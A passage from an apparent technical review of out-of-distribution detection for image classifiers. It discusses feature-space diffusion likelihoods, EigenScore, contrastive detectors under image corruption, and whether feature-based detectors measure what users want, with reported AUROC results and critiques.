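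*AUROC, from Järve and colleagues. "Near" OOD sets resemble the ID set more than "far" ones do.*

The reversal on house numbers (SVHN) disappears with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, where log p₀ detects SVHN with an AUROC of 93.3, while a pixel likelihood typically scores about 10 or less. On CIFAR-10, the feature likelihood comes close to the best baselines, but the distance to the nearest training features, a much simpler method, is better in every column of the table.

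On ImageNet-200, the diffusion model does worse than a single Gaussian with independent features, which takes under a minute to fit. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. Their most stable score there uses the diffusion model's error in predicting added noise, rather than a density. They measure this error with the model conditioned on each of the classifier's five most likely classes. An image counts as familiar if one class gives a clearly smaller error than the others. This score reaches 80.9 on near and 85.7 on far OOD sets, still below the best baselines.

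*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, also from 2025, likewise argues that the problem is the pixel space, not likelihood itself. It reports that a diffusion model's likelihood works about as well as leading detectors when computed on representations from pre-trained encoders.

Both results compare datasets, so they do not settle what happens when somebody edits an image. The first layer of a ResNet is linear, so greying an image by a factor of k shrinks the differences in that layer's output by the same factor. The normalisation layers do not restore the lost contrast, because their constants are fixed during training. Training can still teach the network to give similar features to a vivid and a faded dog. If greying did not change the features at all, it could not hide a house number from the detector, but the detector also could not detect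 a contrast change as a corruption. If the features do change, the entropy identity applies to them as it does to pixels, and an edit that bunches them together can raise their likelihood. The limit set by overlapping histograms also applies, because a feature density still reduces each image to one number.

### EigenScore

A diffusion model can also supply a score that is not a likelihood. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, measure how uncertain the model is when it removes noise. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image x_t, and the spread of the plausible ones forms a covariance matrix. For an ideal denoiser D and noise of standard deviation σ_t, this matrix is

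Cov[x | x_t] = σ_t² ∇D(x_t)

where ∇D contains the rate of change of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. Its largest eigenvalues are the variances in the directions where the model is least certain. The method adds noise to the test image, estimates up to three leading eigenvalues by nudging the input and observing the change in the output, and averages over repeated draws of noise. It then standardises the results at each noise level with statistics from the training images and adds them up.

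EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 86.9 over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 81.7 for the best other method. Its largest gain was on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where it reached 88.4 and the next best method reached 61.8. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN it scored 82.5, well below the 94.4 of a detector based on reconstruction errors.

Shoushtari and colleagues show that a denoiser trained on ID images removes noise from OOD images less accurately than a denoiser trained on those OOD images would. They argue that OOD images therefore always have larger denoising errors in expectation than ID images, so the ranking cannot reverse as it does for likelihoods. This does not follow, because their inequality does not compare errors on OOD images with errors on ID images, and a smooth picture can be easy to denoise even for a model trained on nothing like it. Their ablations include a reversal. When they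 used the same settings for every pair of datasets, a model trained on CIFAR-100 scored 44.8 on CelebA. The score was 70.0 in the main results, for which they chose the noise levels and the averaging rule on validation data.

Under the Gaussian model used earlier for noise and blur, changing an image's contrast would have no effect on this score. If a wave's coefficient has variance S under the model, its variance after observing the noisy image is Sσ_t²/(S + σ_t²), whatever the image looks like. A real denoiser adapts to the image, so contrast can affect the score, but the effect depends on what the network has learned. SVHN's smooth images mostly score as less familiar than CIFAR-10's, which is evidence against a simple version of the idea that smooth or greyed images leave the model less uncertain and therefore look familiar.

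### Contrastive detectors under corruption

Many novelty detectors use no generative model. Some use contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to other images. In *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2024) found that earlier novelty detectors, including contrastive ones, lost accuracy when the test images were corrupted. The problem is therefore not specific to likelihoods. SITN's AUROC of 60 on contrast also supports this.

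Their own detector, UNODE, creates artificial OOD images by strongly altering the training images. The suitable alterations depend on the data: a rotated bottle may still look normal, while a rotated car may not. UNODE therefore passes the altered images through a pre-trained network, measures how far each alteration moves the features, and most often applies the alterations that move them farthest. This raised the average AUROC by 7 percent across benchmarks, and by 5 percent on corrupted images.

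A simple model in the same work shows why the choice of artificial images matters for damaged inputs. Familiar images follow a Gaussian with unit variance, real OOD images follow one whose mean is a distance A away, and the artificial ones follow a third whose mean is farther out in the same direction, at A + 2d. A classifier trained on familiar and artificial images puts its boundary halfway between them. If damage can move any test image towards the boundary by ε, the two error rates add up to

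[1 − Φ(A/2 + d − ε)] + [1 − Φ(A/2 − d − ε)]

With A = 4 and ε = 0.5, this sum is 13 percent for d = 0 and 31 percent for d = 1. If the artificial images are too extreme, the boundary ends up too far out, and real OOD images cross it easily.

The same training determines how the detector responds to contrast. The network learns to flag strongly greyed images if they serve as artificial OOD examples, but it learns to ignore greying if greyed and ungreyed versions count as the same image. Either way, the designer has to anticipate the edit, and alterations outside the range used in training remain untested.

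### Whether feature-based detectors ask the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects to all detectors built on a classifier trained only on ID classes. A network that separates cats from dogs needs to learn only the features that distinguish them, and an aeroplane may have features close to those of cats although it looks nothing like one. Distance in feature space therefore measures whether an image is unusual in the ways that distinguish cats from dogs, rather than whether it came from a different source, which is what the user wanted to know. When an OOD image and an ID image have the same features, no detector that uses only the features can tell them apart, however good its density model is. The paper argues that larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers do not remove this mismatch.

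Features from a network trained on a broader task, as in Kim's similarity measure, make collisions between different images rarer, because separating ImageNet's thousand classes requires many more distinctions than separating cats from dogs. Collisions can still occur, and Kirichenko's flow on EfficientNet features did not reliably separate SVHN from CIFAR-10.

Another reply is that the narrower question is sometimes the useful one. In a full-spectrum evaluation, for example, ignoring contrast is a strength. But this reply does not work for the aeroplane, because the classifier may confidently label it a cat and the detector would not flag the mistake.

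The objection also applies to pixel likelihoods, which mostly measure how easily a model predicts each pixel from its neighbours. The formal argument for density ranking requires OOD images to be spread uniformly over the chosen space, and Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation can always make them uniform. Such a transformation exists for a known OOD distribution with a density, but finding it requires knowing where the OOD images lie. Choosing a feature space therefore involves the same kind of assumption as choosing the reference density in a likelihood ratio.
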